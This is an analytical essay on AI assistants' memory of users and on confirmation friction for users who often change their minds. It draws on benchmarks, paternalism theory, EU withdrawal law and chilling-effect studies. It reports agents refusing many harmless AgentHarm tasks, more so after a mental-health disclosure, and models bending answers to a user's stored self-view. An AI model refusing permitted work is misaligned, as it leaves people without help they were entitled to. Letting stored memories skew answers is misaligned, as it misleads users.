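The chatbot's response to Del Rosario's complaint about work comes close to scepticism. He had said what was bothering him, and the chatbot offered its own explanation based on what it had stored. It may have been right, since a divorce can make a bad day at work harder to bear, but he was better placed to know. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, told the newspaper that chatbots use facts to build a narrative about who someone is and present it to them as fact. She said such narratives can "box you in". One man's experience with an unnamed chatbot can't show how common this is.

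Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, measured how often stored memories about a user wrongly influence a language model's answers. They gave 18 models 500 test cases, each with a question and between 4 and 16 invented memories about the user. In 200 cases, some of the memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life and should not have influenced the answer. Another 200 tested whether a model would change an objective answer to fit the user's stored beliefs or view of herself. In the remaining 100, the memories were useful, so a model could not do well by ignoring all memories. Other language models graded the answers, and human judges ranked a sample of the models in much the same order.

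The median model failed 53% of the tests for unrelated memories, with rates from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Memories of education and formative experiences were especially likely to affect answers to questions about health. The median failure rate was about 98% on the tests involving stored beliefs, but only 16.5% when the memories were useful.

These figures overstate the risk in everyday use. The researchers searched for cases that made models fail and kept the most effective ones. Each model also answered every question in the first two groups three times, and a single bad answer counted as a failure. When the researchers swapped memories at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so a random memory does much less harm than one that seems related to the question. This matters for Maya because "often changes her mind" seems related to almost any request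 that involves a decision, while a memory of her school days would seem relevant much less often.

The label could also come from a joke, if Maya once said that she can never make up her mind. An assistant might well treat the joke as an established fact, because in the tests of stored beliefs, the average failure rate was 94.9% on questions that invited a model to affirm the user's view of herself.

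Filtering the memories reduced one kind of failure but increased another. Pulipaka and colleagues tried passing on only those memories whose meaning was close enough to the question. At the strictest setting, failures caused by unrelated memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having a separate language model choose the memories had smaller effects, cutting the first kind of failure from 50% to 31% and raising the second from 19% to 27%.

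PersistBench covers only conversation. If a chatbot makes an unwanted remark about Maya's indecision, she can at least see it and object. The same memory might affect which steps an agent takes or whether it finishes the job.

Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested whether personal details about the user change what agents do. Eight models attempted tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 multi-step tasks that require tools, with harmful tasks and harmless counterparts. There were three conditions. The first gave the models no information about the user. The second began the request with a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading, films and occasional travel. The third added one sentence to that biography, "I have a mental health condition." GPT-4o scored how fully each agent completed the task, and a separate check recorded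 any refusal along the way.

Several models did worse on harmless tasks with the biography, and worse still with the disclosure. The table gives the average scores for three of them.

| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.2% | 54.6% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |

Refusals account for part of the decline. Opus refused 49 of the 176 harmless tasks with no biography, 67 with the biography and 81 with the disclosure. Most models also refused harmful tasks more often with the biography and disclosure, so the added caution had some benefit.

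The evidence about the disclosure itself is weaker than the table suggests. Compared with the plain biography, the disclosure lowered the average score on harmless tasks for all eight models, but none of these differences was statistically significant after Yildirim corrected for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because testing more models makes it more likely that at least one will show a large difference by chance. For Opus, the correction raised the *p*-value for the drop from 0.017 to 0.073, above the usual limit of 0.05. The fall in all eight scores is suggestive, but the models did the same tasks and read the same sentence, so they don't amount to eight independent experiments.

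The cause is also uncertain. The models may have treated the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, a safety filter may have reacted to particular words, or the extra text may have changed how much attention the models gave to the instructions. Yildirim does not claim that stigma was responsible. In a smaller test with three models, disclosing a physical disability or a chronic health condition did not consistently have the same effect.

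An agent would probably have less reason to refuse ordinary errands. Opus refused more than a quarter of the harmless tasks even without a biography, and few people would tolerate that rate from an assistant that books hotels and cancels subscriptions.

The plain biography accounted for 8.8 of the 14.9 points of Opus's decline, even though a liking for films and travel gives an agent no reason to refuse anything. Anyone testing whether a note about Maya's reversals makes an agent hesitate would therefore have to compare it with both an empty memory and an irrelevant note of similar length. Otherwise they might blame her record for an effect that any extra sentence about her would have had.

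## Whether such friction protects or penalises

An agent that hesitates over an errand because of a stray sentence in its memory isn't acting on any argument. A company that chose to add friction for people like Maya would need one, and the best case for it has five premises:

1. People who have often reversed instructions are likelier than others to regret the present one.
2. Friction prevents some of that regret.
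3. The regret it prevents outweighs the burden on users who meant what they said.
4. Nothing less intrusive would do as well.
5. These users would accept the friction if someone told them about it.

If all five were true, the friction would be hard to object to, because it would do Maya good on balance, she would agree to it, and no gentler method would work as well. The first two have some support. On the figures used so far, Maya has a 16.7% chance of reversing the gym cancellation, against 10% for the average user, and a prompt might catch 17% of reversals. Judging whether something gentler would work as well requires comparing this friction with friction set by the action or chosen by the user. The other two concern the burden on people who meant their request and what those people would accept.

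### The burden on people who meant it

On those figures, the assistant would have to interrupt Maya about 35 times to catch one reversal. In 29 of those cases, she would have stood by her instruction. In another five, she would confirm the instruction when asked, then reverse it later.

Maya at least benefits from her own interruptions. Most people would spend a few extra seconds today to save a fee in the spring. But a company would apply the rule to everyone with a record like hers, and some of them would only lose by it. If users differ moderately, about 16% of people with three reversals in ten have an underlying rate no higher than the average. Their records are the result of bad luck, and they don't need extra prompts any more than the neighbour does.

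The time a confirmation takes is also a poor measure of some burdens. Suppose Maya is cancelling her gym membership because a man there keeps bothering her. She has thought about it for weeks, has told nobody, and wants it over with. A second "Are you sure?" would take her no longer than anyone else, but she would mind it much more.

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, proposed a test for rules that help some people at others' expense. They call a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it brings large benefits to people who make mistakes and costs everyone else little or nothing. Such a rule is worth having if

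*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* − *I* + Δ*π* > 0,

where *p* is the share of people making the mistake, *B* the benefit to each of them, *C* the cost to each of the others, *I* the cost of running the rule and Δ*π* the change in firms' profits.

The extra prompt before Maya cancels a dinner booking barely passes the test from Camerer and colleagues, since it gains her only 3.6 seconds on average, not counting the cost of building the system. A first prompt before the gym cancellation passes easily, but it would pass even for the average user, by about 153 seconds. Camerer and colleagues had in mind rules that treat everyone alike, such as a cooling-off period after a door-to-door sale. Their test supports friction most strongly where the assistant doesn't need to look at Maya's record.

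Applying the test also requires knowing who is making a mistake, which a log of reversals can't show. If Maya learned something from a few weeks without the newsletter, cancelling it was not a mistake, and a prompt that led her to keep it would not have helped her.

An essay in Cato Unbound, an online magazine from the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that the proposals of Camerer and other "new paternalists" run from mild to "downright intrusive". This is a fairly weak argument against a single law, because a legislature can pass the mild proposal and reject the next one. It is stronger against software that learns when to ask for confirmation, because each new prompt could pass the test on its own without anyone deciding how many Maya should get in total.

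### Rules fitted to one person

A defender of friction could say that the real unfairness is treating Maya and her neighbour alike, because they need different protection. Ben-Shahar and Porat make a similar but more general argument in *Personalized law* (2021), which proposes replacing uniform laws with rules that vary from person to person. A skilled doctor would have to meet a higher standard of care than an ordinary one, and the most vulnerable consumers would get stronger protection. They argue that a uniform rule is too strict for some people and too lax for others, and that data about individuals can correct both errors.

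The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott replies that law works through general rules for classes of people, so personalising it means getting rid of it. His objection matters less for an assistant, because an assistant isn't a legal system and most people want it to fit their habits. Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, disputes the claim that personalised rules can serve any goal a lawmaker chooses. He thinks they fit best with welfarism, the view that rules should aim at people's overall welfare. This is a better objection to extra prompts, because the case for them is measured in seconds and pounds, and Maya may care about something else, such as being treated the same as other customers.

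*The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024), a comment on the book, raises the most serious difficulty by arguing that uniform rules protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect. If every customer gets one prompt before ending a contract, Maya can notice that she got two. But when the amount of friction differs for everyone, she has nothing to compare hers with, and an assistant that treats her worse just seems fussy. Ben-Shahar has acknowledged some of the dangers. UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* lists drawbacks including invasion of privacy, the continuation of existing biases and people gaming the system.

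His and Porat's example of the vulnerable consumer also suggests a remedy other than extra prompts. Stronger protection for a consumer usually means a right against someone else, such as more time to return a purchase. An equivalent for Maya would be more time to undo a cancellation, which would leave her as free to act as her neighbour.

Medical scheduling provides evidence that burdens based on predictions about individuals can fall unequally. Clinics expect some patients not to come, so they book more patients than they have slots. When everyone turns up, the patients in the overbooked slots and those immediately after them have to wait. Scheduling software can limit total waiting time and doctors' overtime and idle time by giving the overbooked slots to the patients it predicts are most likely to miss their appointments.

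Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied the effects in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, using data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. They found that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer. This burden fell on the patients who had kept their appointments. Maya would be in much the same position each time the assistant asked her to confirm an instruction she wasn't going to change.

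Samorani and colleagues then changed the software's objective from minimising the waiting time of all patients to minimising that of the racial group predicted to wait longest. This eliminated the racial gap in waiting times, and the schedule was about as efficient as before. Methods that left race out did not achieve both fairness and efficiency.

The comparison with assistants is limited because a missed appointment wastes a doctor's time, while Maya's reversals mostly affect her, and sitting in a waiting room is worse than answering a prompt. Nobody appears to have measured whether some groups reverse instructions to an assistant more than others, but some probably do, since people with unpredictable work shifts have to rearrange plans more often and people whose accents the software mishears have more errors to correct.

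A threshold would magnify any such difference. Suppose everyone changes their mind equally often, but people with steady hours reverse 10% of their instructions, while people with unpredictable shifts reverse 20% because their hours keep changing. A rule that flags anyone who reverses at least three of ten instructions would flag about 7% of the first group and 32% of the second. People with unpredictable shifts would be more than four times as likely to get the extra prompts, though they reverse only twice as many instructions.

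The clinic's remedy wouldn't be easy to apply to an assistant either, because it requires knowing each person's race. An assistant often won't know which group a user belongs to, and guessing would create a new problem. A company could instead ignore the record, and Maya would lose less than seven seconds on any instruction.

### Checking that a choice is voluntary

Averages don't determine whether anyone may interfere with a particular choice. Mill gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without infringing his liberty, since the man doesn't want to fall in the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, Mill would generally let him decide.

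In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg argued that preventing harm to the person who chooses it is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition if the choice is voluntary enough. He accepted interference when ignorance, pressure or a passing state such as panic makes the choice less voluntary than that, and for as long as it takes to find out whether it is voluntary enough. This position is called soft paternalism, as opposed to hard paternalism, which would overrule even a fully voluntary choice for the person's own good. Feinberg also wanted more certainty that a choice is voluntary when the possible harm is more serious or harder to undo.

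Feinberg's theory would allow one prompt before the gym cancellation. The assistant could ask, "Cancel your membership from the end of this month? Rejoining costs £40." This would catch a slip and tell Maya about a fee she may not know about. Once she approves, the assistant would need some sign that this particular choice isn't voluntary to justify another prompt, and her record doesn't provide one. She chose both to cancel the newsletter and to resubscribe, and the second choice doesn't make the first involuntary. The assistant would have better grounds for checking if the neighbour dictated a cancellation at three in the morning, during an argument.

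The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope objects that Feinberg stretches soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. If the standard for a voluntary choice is high enough, hardly any foolish decision will meet it, and anyone who overrules the decision can claim to be protecting the chooser's real will. An assistant could likewise argue that Maya's wish to leave the gym can't be genuine because she will probably want to rejoin. Feinberg's distinction remains useful only if "voluntary" describes her state when she gives the instruction, regardless of what she wants in the spring.

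In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), Richard Arneson defends interfering even with some voluntary choices. In earlier work he suggested that a strict ban on paternalism favours people who choose well over people who choose badly, who are often worse off already. This argument is strong when a voluntary choice could ruin someone's life. A gym membership is too small a matter for it, and three reversals, one of them the assistant's fault, are weak evidence that Maya chooses badly.

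Feinberg and Arneson were thinking mainly about criminal law, which can put people in prison. A confirmation prompt interferes so little that it needs a far weaker justification. It still needs some justification, and checking that the user meant her choice is no longer a good reason once she has said she did.

### What a user would accept

The remaining premise is that users would accept the friction if someone told them about it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein adopt a related condition in *Nudge* (2008), which is that officials should avoid any policy they would be unable or unwilling to defend in public.

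Whether Maya would accept depends on what she hears. She might agree to "We sometimes check before cancelling things that are hard to restore," but she might well refuse "We check with you more than with other people because you reversed three of your last ten instructions, including one that we got wrong." Only the second describes the practice, so her agreement to the first wouldn't support the premise.

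A user who often changes her mind could have good reasons to accept extra confirmations. Bank customers put up with fraud checks on their own payments, and someone who has twice lost a good hotel room by cancelling too quickly may be glad of a pause. But a fraud check protects a customer's money from a thief, while a confirmation saves the user a few seconds and protects her from her own later preference. In return, she has to let the assistant track how often she changes her mind and treat her as changeable. Accepting and refusing are equally reasonable, so the assistant can't presume her answer.

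Users' thanks and complaints would be a poor guide to whether extra confirmations help them. Someone who caught a wrong date because of a prompt will remember it and may say so, while someone who approved 34 unnecessary prompts is unlikely to write in about any one of them. A better test would be to explain the practice to users who have often changed their minds, let them switch it off, and count how many do. No company or researcher seems to have published such a test.

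Even a favourable result wouldn't quite establish the premise. If four in five people kept the friction, one in five would still have refused it, and the others can't agree on their behalf. The company could ask each user separately, but once Maya has answered, it no longer needs an argument about what she would accept.

### When a burden is a penalty

A penalty here means a burden that a user bears because of a past reversal and that the present action doesn't justify. It doesn't have to be intended as a punishment. Feinberg's *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) distinguishes punishments from penalties on the ground that a prison sentence condemns the offender in a way that a parking ticket doesn't. An extra confirmation is closer to the parking ticket, except that the user hasn't broken any rule.

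A fact about the action has to justify the burden, and it has to justify the same burden for anyone in her position. A defender of friction could reply that her record makes the present action riskier for her. But if that were enough, no burden would count as a penalty as long as the record predicted anything at all, and the definition would be useless. Sometimes her history does contain a fact of this kind about the action. If she left this gym last year and paid £40 to rejoin, the assistant can remind her of the fee, as it could remind anyone who had paid it.

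By this standard, the prompt before Maya's dinner cancellation is a penalty, although it is mild, well meant and saves her 3.6 seconds on average. Calling it a penalty doesn't prove that it is wrong, but the company owes her a better reason than that small saving for treating her differently from her neighbour.

Suppose the assistant asks either "This ends a paid contract. Go ahead?" or only "Are you sure?" before a user ends a membership. Neither prompt is a penalty if everyone gets it, but both are if only Maya does. The longer one would also mislead her, because it implies she is being asked because the contract is paid, when her neighbour's contract ended without a question. An honest explanation would mention her record. She would still have to answer an extra question, but she could point out who got the day of the meeting wrong.

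Friction might also fade or grow over time, and fading fits the evidence better. If Maya lets her next 20 instructions stand, her estimated chance of reversing falls from 16.7% back to 10%, and the reason for extra prompts disappears. The prompts would have penalised her, but only for a limited time. Growing friction is much harder to defend. If she reversed her very next instruction, the estimate would rise only to 19.4%, which hardly justifies moving from a prompt to an overnight delay. And if the assistant logs every "no" to a prompt as another reversal, the prompts themselves add to her record and lead to more prompts.

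The wording of a warning can also affect whether it protects or penalises. "Cancelling now loses the joining discount" gives Maya information about the gym that would be just as useful to her neighbour. "You have changed your mind three times" might make her hesitate, but only by making her doubt herself, since it contains nothing about the gym. It is also false, because she changed her mind at most once.

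Friction on starting something is usually easier to justify than friction on stopping it. If the assistant pauses before Maya joins a gym, she keeps her money while she thinks, but if it pauses before she leaves, the gym may take another payment. Cancelling her membership is a mixed case, because it ends a contract but requires the assistant to begin a task. One prompt before the assistant submits the form is reasonable, given the fee. If she says "stop" while it is still filling in the form, it should stop.

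### Orders to stop and withdrawn permissions

An order to stop should take effect at once, however many instructions the user has reversed. An agent deleting Maya's photographs may do so only because she permitted it, and that permission ends when she tells it to stop. If the agent waited for her to confirm the order, it would keep deleting photographs without permission until she answered.

Asking for confirmation before stopping can also do more harm than stopping by mistake. An agent that deletes two photographs a second will delete 20 more during a ten-second prompt. If Maya stopped it by mistake, she can restart it with a sentence. Even if she reversed half of her orders to stop, delaying them would be worthwhile only if restarting the agent were worse for her than the damage it did in the meantime. The agent can stop first and then ask: "I've stopped after 40 photographs. Should I restore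 them?" She can still correct a mistake, and no more photographs are deleted while she decides.

Friction here would also burden the wrong people. If a long record of changing their minds made it harder for users to stop an agent, those with the worst agents would have the most trouble stopping them, because they have to correct them most.

Stopping at once can do harm. An agent that is moving files might have deleted the originals before the copies were complete, and one that is rearranging a trip might have cancelled the old flight but not yet booked the new one. The agent should then take only the steps needed to leave things in a safe state, and tell the user what it has done. Whether this applies depends on the task, so it applies equally to a user who has never changed their mind.

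Withdrawing a permission works the same way. If Maya revokes the assistant's access to her mailbox, it should stop reading her mail before it explains the consequences. If she wants to restore access the next week, the assistant can reasonably ask her to confirm, since granting access exposes more than revoking it.

### The law on changing one's mind

European data protection law has a similar rule for consent to the use of personal data. Under Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can withdraw this consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it (gdpr-info.eu, *Art. 7 GDPR*). Under Recital 42, part of the explanatory text before the articles, consent isn't freely given if the person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment" (copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful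 (official text of Article 7, *Conditions for consent*).

The European Data Protection Board brings together the national data protection authorities. According to its *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a person who consented with one click should be able to withdraw consent as easily, and the organisation must then stop the processing concerned. Giving consent can require more effort. For sensitive data such as health records, the organisation may need an express statement, for instance in writing.

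Suppose Maya gave the assistant access to her mailbox with one click, and the company relies on her consent to process her email. If the company made her confirm twice before ending that access because she often changes her mind, it would probably breach Article 7(3) of the GDPR, which requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it. But the article applies only when consent is the legal basis for using personal data, and a company may rely on its contract with the user instead. The article also doesn't cover most instructions to an agent, such as an order to stop deleting photographs or a request to cancel a gym membership.

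Consumer law also protects some changes of mind about contracts. Under Article 9 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, consumers who buy at a distance or away from the trader's premises generally have 14 days to withdraw "without giving any reason", though they may have to pay for some things, such as returning the goods. A 2023 directive amending it gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from financial services contracts made at a distance "without penalty and without giving any reason", or 30 days for personal pensions.

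The same directive requires traders who sell online to provide a withdrawal function. The consumer selects "withdraw from contract here", enters a name, the contract and an address for the receipt, and then selects "confirm withdrawal". The Council's text says the confirmation is there to prevent unintended withdrawals. It also says that consumers who have logged in should not have to identify themselves again, and that withdrawing should be no more burdensome than making the contract. Every consumer gets one confirmation, however many contracts they have withdrawn from before.

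The rules apply from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Member states first had to write them into national law, and not all did so on time. Belgium had not yet done so on 11 May 2026, according to Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* (2026). By 8 July, K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) described the withdrawal function as in effect in every member state, so Belgium may have caught up by then.

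None of this would decide Maya's case. She pays her gym in pounds, which suggests she is in Britain, and the new function was introduced after Britain left the EU. Even in an EU country, the right of withdrawal wouldn't help her if she had joined at the front desk or more than 14 days earlier. These duties also bind the trader, not an assistant working for the consumer. If an agent withdrew from a contract for her, it would presumably press both buttons itself, so she would never see the trader's confirmation. The agent's prompt would then be her only chance to catch an unintended withdrawal, which is a good reason for it to ask once.

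## Effects on trust and on legitimate changes of mind

Being allowed to change their minds does little for users who have become reluctant to do so. Suppose the assistant books Maya's dinner for seven instead of eight. She could correct it with one sentence, but she has noticed that the assistant asks more questions after she changes something, so she keeps a booking she didn't want, even though nobody refused to change it.

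This would be a chilling effect, in which people give up a legitimate act because they expect someone to record it or hold it against them. Here, a user would keep to an instruction she no longer wants, or stop correcting the assistant, to avoid friction or a worse record. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) gives the legal scholar Jonathon Penney's broader definition, which is people's tendency to censor themselves or hold back when they perceive threats. An extra "Are you sure?" is a very small threat, and nobody appears to have tested whether it has this effect on users of an assistant. The available evidence comes from shops, government surveillance and chatbots that remember personal details.

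### From awareness to changed conduct

The prospect of being tracked would discourage Maya from changing her mind only if she believed that the assistant records her reversals and expected another one to have bad consequences for her. Her belief doesn't have to be true, or even firm. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Germany's Federal Constitutional Court as saying that a person who is unsure whether someone is permanently recording unusual behaviour "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour". Users who suspect that an assistant records their reversals could therefore be discouraged even if it stores nothing about reversals. A secret record would have no such effect until users began to suspect it.

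*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models the expected punishment for dissent based on how likely the authority is to notice it, how much the authority tolerates, and how severely it punishes anything beyond that. When surveillance is perfect, the model predicts that people either do what they want or censor themselves completely, depending on how bold they are and not on how much they want to dissent. An assistant can notice every reversal, since the user has to tell it about each one, but the only "punishment" it imposes is a confirmation prompt.

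Under the rule worked out earlier, Maya would be penalized only slightly for changing her mind. If she reversed her next instruction, her break-even undo time would fall from 353 to about 304 seconds, so she would get additional prompts only for acts that take between five and six minutes to undo. If one instruction in 20 falls in that range, the extra prompts would take about 50 seconds over her next 100 instructions, a delay most people would accept to have dinner at the right time.

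Maya doesn't know the rule, though. If she thinks another reversal will bring a ten-second prompt before everything she asks for, she will expect to lose nearly 17 minutes over the same 100 instructions, and she may accept a slightly early dinner instead of changing it. A company could correct her by publishing the rule, but that would also reveal the record of reversals to users who had never suspected it existed. The wording of the prompt would matter too. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* cites research in which personal legal threats led to more self-censorship than the relevant laws did, and a prompt such as "You have reversed three recent instructions" is very personal.

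### When fewer corrections look like success

Suppose that over 100 instructions the assistant makes 12 mistakes and Maya changes her mind 8 times. If she speaks up every time, her record has 20 reversals, and the earlier formula gives her a 22/120, or 18.3%, chance of reversing the next instruction. If friction keeps her from speaking up about half of the mistakes and half of her changes of mind, her record has 10 reversals, and the estimate falls to 12/120, or 10%, the base rate in the example.

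The friction has not reduced the number of mistakes the assistant makes. Six of them now go uncorrected, and Maya is living with four decisions she no longer wants. A company looking at these figures could wrongly conclude that friction had turned a changeable user into an average one. The estimate may still predict well what she will do, but it no longer shows whether she is getting what she wants, which was the reason for keeping a record.

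The assistant also loses the corrections it most needs. If the company counts silence as satisfaction, a policy that learns from a user's reactions will learn from the six uncorrected mistakes as if they were successes. The checking schedule that Zhou and colleagues proposed would make this worse because it shows fewer prompts as the agent's track record improves, so Maya would see fewer checks on the kinds of step that the assistant was getting wrong.

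People also need corrections to judge how far to trust an assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants talked with an assistant that disagreed with them. In the first, participants received feedback after each conversation, and the assistant became more or less persuasive depending on its history. In the second, 144 psychology undergraduates received no feedback, and the assistant moved their confidence towards its position by 43 to 46 percentage points on average, whatever its history.

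Before the assistant had any track record, it persuaded participants more often when it argued for the truth, so they were not simply gullible. They also didn't choose to go without feedback, whereas Maya knows that her dinner is at the wrong time. The experiment is more relevant to what might happen next. A user who finds corrections tiresome has less reason to look for mistakes, and once she stops looking, she is in much the same position as the participants.

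### Shops that ban frequent returners

Some shops already penalize customers for reversing past purchases. RetailWire's *Should chronic returners be banned?* quotes a policy from Best Buy, the American electronics chain, which warned some customers that it would refuse their returns and exchanges for 90 days because of their pattern of making them. One man claimed on an internet forum that Best Buy barred him in January 2013 after he returned three televisions that had arrived with faulty screens. He said he returned nothing for the next year, and then the shop barred him again over one unopened Blu-ray disc.

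If the story is true, the shop counted its own faulty goods against him, much as an assistant might count the misread meeting against Maya. His year without returns could be a chilling effect, or he may have had nothing to return, and the shop's records would not show which. Other customers have had grievances too. Another RetailWire article reports that many retailers use outside firms to identify people who abuse return policies, and that some of the resulting bans were mistakes.

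Retailers may have a commercial reason to single out some customers. According to Iowa State University's *Newly Published Iowa State Study Suggests Targeting serial returners*, stricter return rules make customers more likely to complain to friends and family, and a retailer may keep more of its customers by applying those rules only to "serial returners". The term covers people who wear or use something once and send it back, but also people who order several sizes and keep the one that fits. The university cites a Narvar survey in which more than half of American online shoppers said they bought more than they intended to keep, so a rule aimed at a few abusers could easily catch a large share of ordinary customers.

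There seem to be no published field data on what customers buy and return after a warning or a ban. The nearest evidence concerns policies that apply to everyone. *The Effect of Return Policy Leniency on Consumer Purchase and Return Decisions* (Janakiraman, Syrdal and Freling, 2016) combined earlier studies and found that lenient policies increased purchases more than they increased returns. Making returns easier was one of the changes that encouraged people to buy. Similarly, users might ask an assistant to do less if it makes things hard to undo. If anything, the case for friction is weaker for an assistant, because a shop loses money on a returned television, while the assistant loses nothing when Maya changes her dinner time.

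### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. He chose 48 articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their views from January 2012 to August 2014. He also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid the topics if they knew the government was watching. Their average rating was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

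Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. Since a simple average can hide a trend that was already under way, Penney also fitted the model

*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D*ₜ + β₃*S*ₜ,

where *Y*ₜ is the number of views in month *t*, *D*ₜ is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, and *S*ₜ counts the months since. β₂ then measures any sudden jump or drop, and β₃ any change in the slope.

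With all 48 articles, the model shows an immediate drop of about 995,000 views, a third of the total for May 2013. Two conflicts in Gaza had caused very large peaks in views of the article on Hamas, so Penney repeated the analysis without it. The drop was then about 694,000 views, or 24%, and views that had been rising by 41,000 a month began to fall by 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia overall fell by about 15% at the same time. Penney subtracted this and attributed the remaining 10% or so to something other than general traffic.

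Other studies found smaller effects. According to Penney, Marthews and Tucker measured a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms, and Preibusch found in data from Microsoft's Bing that changes in behaviour faded quickly. In a laboratory experiment, Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online made people conform.

Penney's study later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The US government hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to examine it. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objects that views peaked in April and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. The model assumes a single break in June, so it will tend to show one there. Salzberg also argues that adding up the views of 48 very different articles hides what happened to each, that views of the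 comparison articles had followed a different pattern even before June, and that data up to 2018 show no long-term decline.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answers that most studies of this type use combined data, and that Salzberg illustrated his case with articles such as "Pakistan" and "Iran", which few people consider sensitive. The four articles rated most sensitive, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, do show a rise, a sudden drop in June and then a decline. Penney also compared models with breaks in March, April, May and June, leaving out one data point at a time to see whether the results held.

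His four articles are an awkward choice, however, because other news could explain the pattern. In April 2013 two home-made bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, and two days later ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser depot in Texas. Many people would have looked up these subjects that spring and lost interest by the summer, even without the NSA revelations. Penney replaced the extreme April figure for ammonium nitrate with an average of the months on either side and still found the pattern, but the news could have raised the figures for those months too.

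An immediate chilling effect is plausible, particularly since the Google study also suggests one, but its size is uncertain. The claim of a lasting effect is much weaker. It is also unclear how much of this would apply to Maya. Readers had reason to fear a government with police and prisons, and they gave up very little by not reading an encyclopedia article. Maya risks only a prompt, and avoiding it would mean accepting a dinner at the wrong time.

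### What people keep out of a chatbot's memory

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 chatbot users in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students or recent graduates. The interviews were about memory like ChatGPT's, in which software retrieves stored text and gives it to the model.

Some of them thought the memory lasted only for one conversation. Others thought the company trained the model on their chats, which could make what they said permanent and perhaps expose it to strangers. Others pictured software that selected or summarised what was worth keeping, and many admitted they didn't know how it worked. The same record would affect these people differently. A user who thinks the assistant forgets everything when she closes the window has no reason to worry about tomorrow's prompts, while one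 who thinks it keeps everything may worry about a record that doesn't exist.

Participants withheld bank details, identity numbers, home addresses, political views and unpublished research. One participant erased identifying details before entering text and rejected memory altogether, preferring each task to be independent of the last. One participant doubted that removing a memory from the screen also removed it from the company's database.

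The most relevant case is a designer who was revising code with a chatbot. The chatbot kept returning to the designer's first requirement, despite later ones, until the designer gave up and started "a completely new environment". The designer was escaping the chatbot's poor memory rather than a penalty, but the consequence was the one described above. The last correction never reached the system that needed it. Maya could do the same by opening a new chat or phoning the restaurant herself, and her record would look a little steadier each time.

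Zhang and colleagues suggest that users could feel watched and censor themselves if a system draws conclusions about them. They didn't measure this, and 18 interviews can't show how common it is. Most of what the participants withheld was also private information, which is different from an instruction to change a booking.

### Stated trust and reliance

Whether people say they trust an assistant is a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Google DeepMind, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days talking to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and neither for a control group.

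Memory made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, how competent or useful they found it, or how much they regretted sharing information. Closeness, competence and usefulness rose over the week in all three groups. After the first session, people with either personalised chatbot said they were less inclined to take its advice than people in the third group. Memory can't explain this difference, because there were no earlier conversations to remember, but the chatbots' different instructions may.

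The behavioural results were a little different. After the fifth session, participants did a task in which the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group when the suggestions were plausible, but no more when they were impossible. Yet the memory group was less willing to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. Their disclosure of personal information also increased faster over the week, although their ratings of the conversations' intimacy did not differ from those of other participants. These behavioural differences are small, and Akbulut and colleagues treat them as exploratory and, unlike the main results, did not correct them for multiple tests.

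Still, the findings count against the idea that memory alone makes people hold back. If anything, people told the chatbot more when it remembered. But nothing bad happened to them when they did, and the chatbot had instructions not to speculate about them beyond what they had said. The experiment therefore tested what people do when they believe an assistant remembers but don't expect bad consequences. According to the account given earlier, that belief alone shouldn't change what they do.

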